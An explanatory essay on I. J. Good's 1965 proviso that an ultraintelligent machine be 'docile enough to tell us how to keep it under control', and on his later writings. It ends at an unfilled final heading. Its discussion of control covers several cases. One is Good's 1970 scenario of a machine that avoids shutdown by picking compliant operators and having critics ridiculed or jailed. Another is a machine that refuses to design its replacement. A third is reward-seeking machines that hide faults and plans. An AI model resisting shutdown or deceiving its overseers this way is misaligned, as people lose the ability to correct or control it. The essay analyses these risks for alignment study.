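# I. J. Good's Docility Proviso: "Docile Enough to Tell Us How to Keep It Under Control"

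## What did Good argue in 1965?

The British statistician Irving John Good discussed machines more intelligent than people in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper that is mostly about the brain. He argued that once people had built a machine far more capable than any human mind, they would need to invent nothing further, since machines could do the inventing. His docility proviso was the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". "Ultraintelligent machine" was Good's term, and later writers usually say "superintelligence".

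Discussions of the proviso now use two newer terms. The "control problem" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do", a definition that *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) takes from his 2014 book. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines "alignment" as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Effective controls might contain a badly aligned system, and a system that nobody could stop might still do what people want.

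Good was born Isidore Jacob Gudak in London in 1916. He took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and joined the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in May 1941. He was the main statistician there under Alan Turing and then under two of Turing's colleagues, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. After the war he lectured at Manchester, and from 1948 to 1959 he worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. According to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009), he used his spare time during his intelligence work to develop Bayesian statistics, which most statisticians then rejected. Bayesian statistics treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them in light of evidence. When the paper came out, he was a senior research fellow at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. He moved to Virginia Tech in 1967 and died in 2009. Stanley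 Kubrick called on him while making *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*.

### A paper mostly about the brain

Good's paper appeared in 1965, in volume 6 of the serial *Advances in Computers*. He based it on talks he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963, finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. He was then a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research body. He did not present the idea of runaway machine intelligence as new, and referred readers to three of his earlier pieces, the first a book review from 1951.

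Good's paper is about fifty pages long, excluding references. The proviso appears near the start, in a section of about four pages on the value of an ultraintelligent machine, and the argument containing it is three sentences long. Good spends twenty pages on a theory of how groups of neurons store memories, eleven on information retrieval, and most of the rest on communication and meaning.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to be extremely expensive, so he wanted to know how the brain does its work so efficiently. The brain's recall impressed him most. Computers of the day could already store as many statements as a person learns in a lifetime, but they could not find the relevant one the way a person does.

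Good treated recall as a kind of library search. A reader supplies index terms W₁ to Wₘ and wants the document D that they most probably point to. If the terms give independent information about the document, Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability on new evidence) takes a simple form:

log P(D | W₁, …, Wₘ) = log P(D) + I(D : W₁) + … + I(D : Wₘ)

Here P(D) is the probability that D is the right document before the reader names any term, and I(D : W) is the logarithm of the factor by which the term W multiplies that probability. The contributions of the terms add up, but words in ordinary language depend heavily on one another, so the sum needs corrections for pairs of words, triples and so on. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, and no practical sample of text would contain enough examples of them all. People can manage without such examples. Someone who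 has never seen "ferry" and "fare" together can still tell that they go together as "bus" and "fare" do. Good thought a machine would need some similar way of grouping words into clumps and estimating the probability of things it had never observed.

To explain how the brain does it, Good modified a theory of the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large set of neurons that fire together for up to about half a second. P. M. Milner then pointed out that such assemblies would fill the whole cortex if nothing held them back, and added the assumption that neurons tend to inhibit their neighbours. Good added smaller groups inside each assembly, which he called subassemblies. These typically stay active for about ten seconds after the assembly breaks up, and their traces help to select the next thought. He gave the example of a man reciting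 the digits of pi. If no run of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, the last six digits always determine the next one, and the fading traces of six assemblies are enough to keep the recitation going.

Good thought that the meaning of a sentence was physically a set of these subassemblies. He argued that meaning exists for efficiency. If a person could express every proposition in a hundred different ways, a brain that stored sentences would need 10,000 links for every pair of associated propositions, while a brain that stored meanings would need one. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would have to work with meanings too.

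All this concerns whether and how anyone could build the machine, and has little to do with what would follow if someone did. Good allowed that the first ultraintelligent machine might not use a large neural network, and the argument about its consequences would be the same in that case.

### The argument step by step

Set out in order, with the wording mostly modernised, the argument runs as follows.

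1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better still.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make,
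6. on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are nearly true by definition. A machine that outdid people at mathematics, chess and poetry but was a poor engineer would not be ultraintelligent under Good's definition, so any ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than the people who made it. Step 3 is therefore hard to deny. But the definition is also very demanding, and the three sentences of the argument give no reason to think that anything will ever meet it.

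Step 3 alone doesn't establish step 4. Good says that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he doesn't say how fast each machine would improve on the last. Suppose ability could be measured on a scale, and the first machine designed a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designed one 1% better, the next managed 0.1%, and so on. Every machine would design a better one, as step 3 requires, but none would ever be more than about 11% better than the first. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink like that, and that the machines have the time and materials to build what they design.

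The machines must also be willing to design better ones, and unwillingness is the only obstacle of this kind that Good considered. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until it was unrecognizable. This addresses the motive in the story, since a machine that upgrades itself keeps its job, but it would not work against a machine that had no interest in improvement.

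Good also answered an objection about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the price. He took Bowden's remark as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. Good's factor of two is a guess with no calculation behind it, but his reply requires only that the extra cost of going past the human level be small compared with the extra value.

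Step 5 says that people would no longer need to invent things, because the machines would be better at it. Good does not predict that people will stop. The proviso qualifies this step, not the previous one. In the argument as Good wrote it, the explosion does not depend on docility, because a machine that was not docile could design better machines just as well as one that was. But without docility, people could not be sure that it was safe to leave invention to the machine. Whether the proviso also requires obedience, good advice or both is open to interpretation.

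### What the machine would be worth

After stating the argument, Good considered how much an ultraintelligent machine might be worth. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good called this sum a "keynes" and suggested that the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times as much. He doubted that anyone would invest more than about a thousandth of a keynes, or 100 million pounds, in building it. At those values, the investment would break even on average if the chance of success were only one in a thousand million.

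The sum is this favourable only if the machine is a benefit. Good recognised this, and wrote that the machine's value was enormous "although the sign is uncertain". He weighed a good chance that the human race would survive indefinitely against the possibility that it would become redundant. He expected the machines to create social problems but thought they might also be able to solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". He did not connect the uncertain sign with the proviso, which appears only three paragraphs earlier, though an uncontrollable machine is an obvious way for the value to turn out negative.

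Despite these doubts, Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In his conclusions, which he labelled as primarily his own opinions, he judged it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He also repeated that it would be the last invention people need make. This time he gave the intelligence explosion as the reason and left out the proviso, as did many who later quoted him.

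## What exactly does the proviso require?

Good did not define "docile" when he stated the proviso, and did not return to the condition in the paragraphs that follow. Readers have to infer what he required from the wording and from what he wrote about the machine elsewhere in the paper.

### "Docile enough to tell us"

"Docile" can mean "teachable" or "submissive", and the two senses suggest rather different machines. "Teachable" is the older sense. Lewis & Short's *dŏcĭlis*, an entry in a standard Latin dictionary, translates the word's Latin source as "easily taught". In late fifteenth-century English, "docile" meant "apt or willing to learn", according to Oxford Learner's Dictionaries' *docile*. The "submissive" sense dates to 1774, according to owad's *docile*, a vocabulary page.

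Good could have meant either sense, but the newer one was probably more usual by his time. Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary's *Docile* (1913) marks "teachable" as obsolete and gives the current meaning as "disposed to be taught; tractable; easily managed". Collins English Dictionary's *docile* (2012) puts "easy to manage, control, or discipline" first and labels "ready to learn" as rare. The older sense had not died out everywhere, since the late nineteenth-century Century Dictionary, whose entry oneworddaily's *Docile* reprints, lists "teachable" without marking it as obsolete or rare.

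The proviso's wording also fits the newer sense of "docile" better. It requires the machine to tell people something, which a submissive machine would do when asked, while being teachable is about taking in what people say. The older sense has some support in the rest of the paper. Good expected teaching the machine to resemble teaching a child, and he wanted it to be fluent in ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it rapidly and it could later teach the instructor. He may have had in mind a good pupil that eventually explains itself to its teacher.

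In either sense, docility is a lasting disposition. Merriam-Webster's *Definition of docile* distinguishes "docile", which implies a predisposition to submit to control or guidance, from "obedient", which implies compliance with demands or requests. A machine might have complied with every request so far without being disposed to comply with the next.

The word "enough" limits how much docility Good asked for. The machine need only be docile enough to tell people how to control it, and it could be stubborn about everything else. This answers the suspicion that the proviso is circular because a docile machine is already under control. A machine might cooperate long enough to describe a method of control that would still work if its cooperation ended, just as a sleepwalker can tell his family, while awake, to lock the front door at night. The word "keep" implies that the machine tells people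 this while they still have control, not after they have lost it.

Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, objects to the phrase in *Good 1964*, a post on his blog, flyingpenguin. To him it sounds like men who treated educated women as a dangerous challenge. He also compares it to colonial rule and to denying Black Americans education to keep them docile. He suggests thinking about containing intelligence the way people think about filtering water or directing energy, and measuring the losses properly instead of assuming that every gain brings a loss.

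The word does have these associations. Oxford Learner's Dictionaries gives the example "a cheap and docile workforce", and Merriam-Webster's *Word of the Day* (2020) quotes the actor Elisabeth Moss rejecting the idea that women have to be docile. But Ottenheimer's historical parallel fails in an important way, because the oppressors he describes kept people ignorant so that they would stay docile, while Good wanted people to teach the machine and expected it to eventually know far more than they did.

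The objection is stronger if the machine has interests of its own, because controlling it could then wrong it. Good saw that a machine might have interests. In the same section as the proviso, he listed two "ethical problems": whether a machine could feel pain, especially one with chemical artificial neurons, and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it is obsolete. He answered neither question and did not connect them with docility, but they are connected. If controlling the machine effectively means hurting it or taking it apart, the proviso requires a machine that will tell people how to do that.

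### Who is "us", and what is "it"?

Good's sentence is about the last invention that "man" need make, so "us" most naturally means humanity. But a machine has to tell particular people. Good expected the machine to be expensive, so those people would be its builders and funders. If it told only them, they could control it and everyone else would depend on their goodwill. If it told everyone, a rival or a thief could use what it said to take control of the machine.

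Good did not say which he meant. The broad reading suits his conclusion better. People with no control over the machine would have good reason to keep inventing, if only to protect themselves, so the machine would not be the last invention that humanity needed.

The word "it" is harder to interpret. Grammatically, it refers only to the first ultraintelligent machine. But that machine matters so much in Good's argument because it would design better ones, which would do most of the later inventing. In his Introduction, Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, and asked who he was to guess what principles they would use. A method of controlling the first machine might not work on a successor built on different principles. The first machine itself might also change, since Good thought it could improve itself "out of all recognition".

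If the proviso covers only the first machine, it is too weak to support Good's conclusion. People who could control that machine but not its successors would still need to invent a way to control the successors. The first machine might solve this by describing a method general enough for all later machines. People might also use the first machine to control the second, and the second to control the third. Or each new machine might be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

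Relying on each machine in turn is risky over a long series. Suppose every new machine has a 99% chance of being docile, whatever the earlier ones were like. The chance that all of the first *n* machines are docile is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.61 for 50 machines and 0.37 for 100. Since Good expected an intelligence explosion, he should have had a long series in mind.

An earlier version of the idea did cover the whole series. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He added that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". This condition concerns the aims of machines in general, whereas the 1965 proviso concerns what one machine will tell people. A machine that aimed to serve people would presumably tell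 them how to control it if they asked, but a machine could tell them without having that aim.

### Four conditions

For the machine's advice to keep it under control, four things have to be true:

1. The machine knows a method by which people could control it.
2. It reports that method truthfully.
3. People can check that the method works.
4. People can carry the method out.

Docility bears only on whether the machine reports truthfully, and it does not guarantee even that, because a submissive machine might tell people what they would like to hear. Read strictly, Good's phrase "tell us how" does require a correct method, since someone who gives a false recipe has not told anybody how to bake the cake. The machine must therefore know a correct method, but docility, the only quality Good asked for by name, does not supply that knowledge.

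Ultraintelligence, as Good defines it, does not guarantee that the machine would know how people could keep it under control. The machine far surpasses every human intellectual activity, so it should find any method of control that a human being could find. But the definition only compares the machine with people, and does not imply that it can solve every problem. There may also be no method to find, in which case a perfectly docile machine would report that people had no way to keep it under control. That would be well worth knowing, particularly before anyone built the next machine, but it would not satisfy the proviso.

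Checking matters because people who cannot test the method have only the machine's word that it works, and the machine may not be honest. Even an honest machine might describe a correct method that rests on reasoning nobody can follow, and people would have no way to tell it from a mistaken one.

A method that people have understood and tested can still be useless if they don't follow it. Suppose the machine correctly tells its owners that it is safe as long as they run it at a thousandth of its full speed. Owners with competitors might refuse, or might agree and then cheat. This again raises the question of who "us" is, because the more people have to cooperate for the method to work, the less its success depends on the machine.

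### Does the machine have to find the method itself?

On a strong reading of the proviso, only the machine can work out how to control it, so people can't control it unless it tells them how. James Barrat took this view in his book *Our Final Invention*. A course page at Roanoke College quotes him as writing that control of an ultraintelligent machine "isn't a given" and that "the machine will have to tell us itself". On a weak reading, the machine's help would be enough, but people might also find a method on their own.

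The phrase "provided that" can be read in two ways. "You can borrow the car, provided that you fill the tank" normally means that filling the tank is both necessary and sufficient. Read that way, the proviso rules out any other means of control, which is the strong reading. But writers also use "provided that" to mean little more than "if", and then Good's sentence leaves open what happens when people already have their own method of control. If they do, the machine could be the last necessary invention without telling anyone how to control it.

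Good's remarks about the machines give some support to both readings. He expected his theory of the brain to explain part of the first machine's behaviour, so its builders would have some understanding of it and might work out some controls themselves, which favours the weak reading. He made no such claim about the later machines. If "it" covers them too, the strong reading becomes much more plausible, because people would be trying to control machines that they had not designed and whose principles they might not know.

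If the strong reading is right, people will have no method of control when they first switch the machine on, so they can rely only on its docility until it tells them how to control it. If the weak reading is right, they can prepare methods beforehand and use the machine's advice to improve them.

### The point that science fiction made

Right after the proviso, Good remarked that it was curious how seldom anyone made "this point" outside science fiction. "This point" could mean the proviso, in which case he was complaining in 1965 that serious writers neglected the control of intelligent machines. It could also mean the intelligence explosion, or the last-invention claim that follows from it, and then the remark is not about control.

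The text after Good's remark about science fiction suggests that he was referring to the intelligence explosion, although the proviso is nearer to the remark and machines that turn on their makers were a staple of science fiction. He first discusses a story in which a machine would not design a better one for fear of losing its job, which raises a difficulty for the explosion. He then takes Bowden's objection about cost as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the explosion, which is much the same complaint as the one about science fiction. Neither paragraph mentions control, so the remark is poor evidence that Good thought others were neglecting the proviso.

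There is better evidence that he wanted people to take the dangers seriously. Three paragraphs after the proviso, he called his remarks "very real and urgent" and "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction". Those remarks covered the possibility that the human race might become redundant and the questions about pain and dismantling, but not control.

The paper's Conclusions repeat the last-invention claim without the proviso and give no sign that Good regarded that condition as essential. He called it more probable than not that the machine would arrive in the twentieth century and be the last necessary invention. If he still thought that this depended on docility, he must also have thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be docile, since two things can't together be more likely than not unless each of them is. He did not state or defend that estimate in the Conclusions.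 More likely he was shortening an earlier sentence and dropped the part that seemed least important to a summary of a paper about the brain.

### How much depends on docility

Good's valuation of the machine at a megakeynes, or about £10¹⁷, with an uncertain sign, shows how much he dropped.

A simple illustration, which is not Good's, brings the sign in. Let *q* be the chance that the project produces an ultraintelligent machine, and let *p* be the chance that the machine is docile if it does. Count a docile machine as worth +1, meaning one megakeynes, and a machine that is not docile as worth −*L*. Not building the machine counts as zero. The cost is small enough to ignore, since the £100 million that Good thought investors might provide is only a thousand-millionth of a megakeynes. The expected value of the project is then

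*q* × [*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*]

and it is positive only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

If an uncontrolled machine would do as much harm as a docile one would do good, *L* is 1 and the chance of docility, *p*, has to exceed 0.5. If it would do nine times as much harm, *L* is 9 and *p* has to exceed 0.9. If *p* were 0.8 in that second case, the bracket would be 0.8 − 1.8, or −1, so successfully building the machine would bring an expected loss of one megakeynes. The threshold does not depend on the chance of success, *q*, but when *p* is below the threshold, a higher *q* makes the expected loss larger.

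The illustration favors docility because it assumes that a docile machine is always a benefit. If the benefit depends on all four conditions, *p* must be the chance that all of them hold. Suppose each has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it do. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which is high enough when *L* is 1 but much too low when *L* is 9.

Counting the alternative as zero may be unfair to Good, however, since he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. If not building it would mean a loss of *N*, the threshold falls to (*L* − *N*) / (1 + *L*). With *L* at 9 and *N* at 4, a chance of docility above 0.5 is enough. If people face extinction without the machine, and an uncontrolled machine would do nothing worse, then *N* equals *L* and any chance of docility would justify building it. Someone who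 believed Good's opening sentence could therefore doubt that the machine would be docile and still want to build it. Good gave no argument for that sentence in his Introduction.

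## What did Good think would make a machine docile?

In the 1965 paper, Good gave no method for making a machine docile. He came closest when he described how people would educate it. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to learn from experience by "positive and negative reinforcement" (reward and punishment), with a human being doing much of the teaching. This was a plan for making the machine intelligent, and he did not say it would also make it docile. He wrote more directly about what machines should or might want in a lecture published in 1959 and in papers of 1970 and 1982, with a different suggestion each time.

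### Educating the machine

Good preferred teaching the machine to programming it, partly because programming it to handle meanings might require a "canonical language", in which every statement has one standard form. He thought such a language would be extremely difficult to design and perhaps logically impossible. A neural network might learn meanings for itself, as a child does, if its designers chose the right settings and connected it properly to its inputs and outputs. He suggested making the machine partly a robot, with sight, touch and artificial limbs, because concrete activity would make it easier to teach.

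He also thought that builders could make up for a poor design by making the machine larger. A carelessly designed machine of 10¹³ components might be as educable as a well-designed one of 10⁹. People who built the careless version would presumably understand it less well, so they would depend more on its education to make it behave.

Good supposed that a newborn's brain has pleasure centres that respond when a sound the baby makes matches one it has just heard, so the child enjoys imitating people before anyone teaches it. Its parents build on this disposition by rewarding it with attention when it pronounces a new sound, and it stops using words that bring punishment. Such a child is docile in the old sense of "teachable". The builders of a machine would have to give it a similar disposition at the start, and Good did not say what that would be.

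Teaching by reward also depends on a teacher who can tell good work from bad, as someone who knows arithmetic can spot and punish a wrong sum. Good expected the machine to end up teaching its instructor, who by then could often reward only what looked right to him. The proviso concerns a machine that has already reached that stage. Human teaching also might not extend beyond the first machine, since people would not design the later ones.

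Fluency in ordinary language would make the machine easier to instruct, but a machine can understand an instruction without following it. Good's own definition of meaning allows for this. He suggested measuring what a statement T means to a person or machine by its effect on what that person or machine thinks next:

log [ P(A | S, G, T) / P(A | S, G, not-T) ]

Here A is a possible next thought, S is the sequence of thoughts leading up to it, and G is the hearer's frame of mind. The top line is the probability of A if someone has told the hearer that T is true, and the bottom line is its probability if someone has said that T is false. The values for every A, S and G together represent the meaning of T.

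Suppose an engineer tells two machines that he is about to switch them off. One thinks next of saving its work, and the other thinks of locking the door. The statement means something to both, and the second may have understood it perfectly well. Good noted that people feel they have understood a statement when it affects them in the way they think the speaker intended, but he chose to leave the speaker's intentions out of his theory of meaning. That was reasonable for his purpose, but a theory of docility would have to include them.

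### What the learning rule trains

Good proposed a rule for how the network would learn. Each artificial synapse, the junction through which one artificial neuron affects another, has one of a fixed set of strengths. If the synapse goes unused for a certain time, its strength has a small probability of dropping one step. If the synapse is "successfully used", its strength has a small probability of rising one step. The probabilities must be small because the strengths would otherwise change too quickly for the machine to be useful.

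In his account of the brain, Good added that a strong synapse is more likely than a weak one to lose strength when idle and less likely to gain it when used. This keeps the synapses from all reaching full strength, which he said would be disastrous.

A simple version, with invented numbers, shows what the rule does. Let strengths run from 0 to 10. In each short period, a synapse of strength *s* rises one step with probability 0.01 × (1 − *s*/10) if it is in use, and drops one step with probability 0.01 × *s*/10 if it is idle. If it is in use for a fraction *f* of the periods, rises and drops balance when

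*f* × (1 − *s*/10) = (1 − *f*) × *s*/10

which gives *s* = 10*f*. A synapse that is in use 70% of the time therefore settles at a strength of about 7. Its strength is a record of how busy it has been.

Good called a synapse "successfully used" if it simply helped to activate or inhibit a neuron, so a synapse that helps to produce a lie also counts as successful. Thirty years later, he similarly told Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, that connections in such a network could become stronger or weaker "according to the amount of use".

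The teacher's rewards must therefore act at some other point. Perhaps a reward makes certain circuits fire more often, and this use then strengthens them. Good did not explain the connection. He used the word "reinforcement" both for what a teacher does to a pupil and for the strengthening of a synapse, which makes the omission easy to miss.

Even if rewards worked as Good hoped, they would shape the machine's behaviour without determining its motive. Suppose a teacher rewards a machine whenever it reports a fault in its own design, and it becomes very good at this. It may now want people to know about the faults, or it may only want the reward that reports bring. Either motive would produce the same behaviour during the lessons. But a machine that only wanted rewards would not report a fault if the teacher could not have found it and repairing it would reduce the machine's future rewards.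 This case matters because the proviso requires the machine to tell people things they don't know.

Good had the concepts to describe this problem. He accepted the principle that a rational agent maximises expected utility by weighing how probable each outcome is and how much the agent values it. The 1965 paper discusses probabilities at length, but not what an ultraintelligent machine would value or who would decide that.

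He did describe a control system in detail, but it works inside the machine. Following the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, he assumed that a central region of the brain restrains the cortex, sending out more inhibition as the cortex becomes more active. This keeps one thought from setting off the whole cortex, and Good wanted his artificial network to have a similar arrangement. It limits the amount of activity whatever the machine is thinking about, so a machine plotting against its makers would need it as much as a docile one.

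### The machine that would not design its replacement

Good came closest to discussing disobedience in the 1965 paper with the science fiction story about the machine that feared for its job. He allowed that machines might be "egotistical" and relied on this one to improve itself. He did not argue that builders would avoid giving a machine such a motive, or that its teachers would train it out.

This keeps progress going by letting the machine have its way. People who asked for a replacement, perhaps because they had found something wrong with the machine, get a more powerful version of it instead. That version may still be egotistical, and it has learned that it can refuse. Good offered this only to defend his argument for an intelligence explosion, and it would make things worse as a response to a machine that is not docile.

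The answer also shows that Good did not assume ultraintelligent machines would be unselfish. It comes in the paragraph right after the proviso, but he did not ask what an egotistical machine would tell people about controlling it.

### 1959: giving machines an aim

Good had come closer to the question of motives in the earlier lecture. He delivered it at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, and IBM published it the following June. Most of it concerns the perceptron, an early artificial neural network invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Good was not very impressed by the results so far. He had heard only a rumour that a perceptron could tell squares from circles.

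In the simplest perceptron, the experimenter acts as the teacher. Each unit in the middle layer receives signals from a set of sensory points. If *x* of the active points excite the unit and *y* inhibit it, its output is (*x* − *y*)*v*, where *v* is a number called the unit's value. Each unit feeds one of two responses. The experimenter decides which response is satisfactory and reinforces it. Reinforcement raises *v* for the units that feed that response, so the machine becomes more likely to give it to similar inputs. The 1965 rule for synapses, by contrast, does not include a teacher.

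But the perceptron learns only which response to give. In the same lecture, Good defined learning for an organisation that has an aim and a procedure for trying to achieve it. The organisation learns if it uses experience to change its procedure in a way that tends to improve it. It may also get better at improving its procedure, which Good called learning of type II, and there can be further types above that. A chess program that aims to win might learn better openings, and then learn how to pick up new openings faster. On this definition, no amount of learning of any type would give the program a different aim, because every improvement makes it better at pursuing the aim it already has.

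The aim must therefore come from somewhere other than learning, which fits Good's advice, at the end of the lecture, to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". He did not say how to do this. One obstacle may be the difficulty of expressing in conscious terms what is unconscious, which he mentioned when discussing skills such as recognising a face. People who can recognise good service may likewise be unable to write down what it consists of.

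Good also described how a machine could become less dependent on its teacher's rewards. If it could detect that it had found a better way of classifying its experiences, it could "reward" itself, just as a child takes pleasure in understanding things. Good remembered feeling this pleasure at the age of three. He suggested that designers might have to choose how much weight a machine gave to understanding compared with giving correct responses. A machine that gave understanding a lot of weight might be an excellent scientist. It would also have a goal that its teacher had not chosen and could not easily take away.

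"Serving human beings" can mean doing what people ask, as a valet does, or refusing them, as a doctor may. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines built "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise people who resist. lukeprog (2012) recounts the story in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, in a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI. The machines have been given something very like Good's aim, but they fit the proviso poorly, because a machine that was sure it served people best when nobody could interfere would have a reason not to tell them how to control it.

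The lecture's one practical proposal is to do more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers. Good thought that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size for an explosion, so people would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He thought the simulation work would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. A longer transition might also let builders test whether they could give a weaker machine an aim before relying on a stronger one to have it, though Good did not make that argument.

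### 1970: watching the machine's motives

By 1970 Good was more worried. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he repeated the argument that an ultraintelligent machine might arrive within a few decades and proposed that someone start an association to deal with the dangers. He also explained, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces, why people could not rely on switching off the machine's power, a precaution Turing had mentioned in 1951.

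Good's machine stays on by removing the people who would be willing to switch it off, although the switch itself works throughout. It begins by recommending who should operate it and that they be well paid, and it selects older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

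The first steps of this story are a problem for Good's 1965 proviso, which made safety depend on what the machine told people. In the story, which he told five years later, the machine takes over partly by giving people the advice they ask for about how to run it. A docile machine might also recommend choosing experienced operators and paying them well, so people could not tell from the recommendation alone which kind of machine they had.

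Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", "if possible, just as we should with politicians". This is a modest standard, since voters often misjudge politicians even with rival candidates and a free press to help them. A machine that could ridicule its critics and choose its own operators would weaken both checks. Good put "motivation" in quotation marks, perhaps because he was unsure that machines could have motives in the full sense, but a machine that acted as this one does would be just as dangerous without them.

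Good did not say how people could observe a machine's motives. They could ask it, but it might lie or be mistaken. Good defined the meaning of a statement by the thoughts likely to follow it, but he did not assume that the person or machine could find those probabilities by introspection. If a machine cannot be sure what it would think next, it may not know what it would do with more power either, which would make even an honest report that it was docile less reliable.

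lukeprog summarises the 1970 passage as an argument that people must focus on the machine's motivations, which makes it sound closer to the 1959 advice than it is. In 1959 the advice was to give machines an aim, whereas in 1970 it was to look out for a bad one. Good did not say what people should do if they found one, but if they noticed early, they might still be able to use the switch.

The proposed association helps clarify what he meant by the proviso. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and "the safeguards" by 1980, and called this his main reason for raising the matter. He thought it worth doing even if the machine was unlikely to arrive soon, because the consequences would be so great. Discussing safeguards beforehand would have little point if only the machine could work them out, so by 1970 Good apparently believed that people could make some progress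 without its help. This supports the weaker reading of the proviso, at least as a statement of his later view.

Despite his concern, Good saw a role for computers in politics, and the same article proposes "press-button peace", based on computerised international cooperation. He also thought there could be worse outcomes than losing control. If machines replaced people and were not conscious, he wrote, their society might go on in a complex way, but nobody would be there to find it interesting. He gave this "zombie" world a value of zero. He thought many past human societies, where most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, had negative value and so were worse. Someone who accepts that valuation has less reason to insist on docility than someone who thinks extinction worse than any human history. But the valuation covers only a world with no conscious beings left, not how people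 would fare while the machines were taking over.

### 1982: asking the machine about ethics

In *Ethical machines* (1982), Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be able to infer ethical systems from existing literature, and gave this as a reason not to fear it. People would then not have to write down a complete set of values for the machine.

This is a good answer to the worry that a machine would harm people because it did not understand what they cared about. Williamson's machines might have done better if they had understood why people object to being lobotomised. But a machine can know what an ethical system requires without wanting to follow it, just as an atheist can be an expert on canon law. The machine in Good's 1970 story could use such knowledge to predict which of its plans people would object to, and hide those plans.

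The literature also contains many ethical systems that disagree with one another. A machine that inferred all of them correctly would still need a way to choose between them. Choosing the one that seemed most widely held might have led it to approve of slavery in some periods, and to find the one with the best arguments, it would have to settle questions that philosophers have not settled.

Good was aware of this difficulty. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, he observed that the philosophical problems were "nowhere near solution" after 2,500 years, and asked whether people had to solve them before designing an adequate ethical machine. He thought people could not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the problems. Current plans to have AI systems do safety research follow a similar order.

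This approach is attractive because it gives the hardest problem to the best available thinker, but people would have the machine before they had the answers. In the meantime it would need some other reason to behave well and answer honestly, which is roughly what Good had called docility in 1965. People would also have to decide whether to accept its conclusions. Suppose it told them that the correct ethical theory required them to hand over control of their governments. They had asked the machine because they had no agreed solution, so they could not check its answer against one. They might find its argument convincing, but a machine that far surpassed them could probably make a bad argument convincing too.

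### One view or several?

These suggestions could be parts of a single plan. Builders would give the machine the aim of serving people and teach it by reward and punishment. It would learn from human writings what good service requires. People would watch its motives in case it had not adopted that aim, and would meanwhile ask it for help with the philosophical problems and with controlling it. Some parts of the plan would make up for weaknesses in others. For instance, the ethics the machine inferred could clarify what "serving" means, and the aim of serving would give it a reason to act on those ethics.

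Some of these ideas are hard to reconcile, and Good did not combine them in this way himself. The machine he described in 1970 understands people well enough to pick operators who will not resist it and to turn the public against its critics. It could surely work out an ethical system from books. If that ability is a reason not to fear a machine, Good should have found this one less alarming, but his point was that people would have to be very careful with it.

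The aim he recommended in 1959 could also conflict with the ethics he hoped for in 1982. A machine that studied ethics for itself might conclude that it ought to serve animals too, or that nobody should force a thinking machine to serve at all. Good had asked whether a machine could feel pain. People who wanted an ethical machine would have to consider whether such a conclusion was right, even if it disappointed those who wanted a servant.

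Good generally paid more attention to what a machine would be disposed to do than to physical barriers. When he discussed one such barrier, the power switch, he explained how it could fail. He also repeatedly left an important part of the problem to the machines. In 1959 the outcome depended on how they handled it, in 1965 the machine was to tell people how to control it, and in 1982 it might solve the philosophical problems. The only time he gave people a job that would continue after the machine was running was in 1970.

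His confidence varied more. In 1982 he gave a reason for not fearing the machine. But in biographical notes from 1998, quoted in Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he suspected that it would cause human extinction, because international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over.

It is therefore risky to use one of these texts to explain another, and in particular to read the 1959 aim into "docile". Good cited the 1959 lecture in the sentence just before the proviso, as a source for the intelligence explosion, so he had not forgotten it and could have repeated that machines should aim to serve human beings. He may have thought that "docile" meant the same thing in fewer words, or decided that it was enough for the machine to tell people how to control it, whatever its aims were. The 1965 paper does not show which.

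## Did the proviso anticipate the control and alignment problems?

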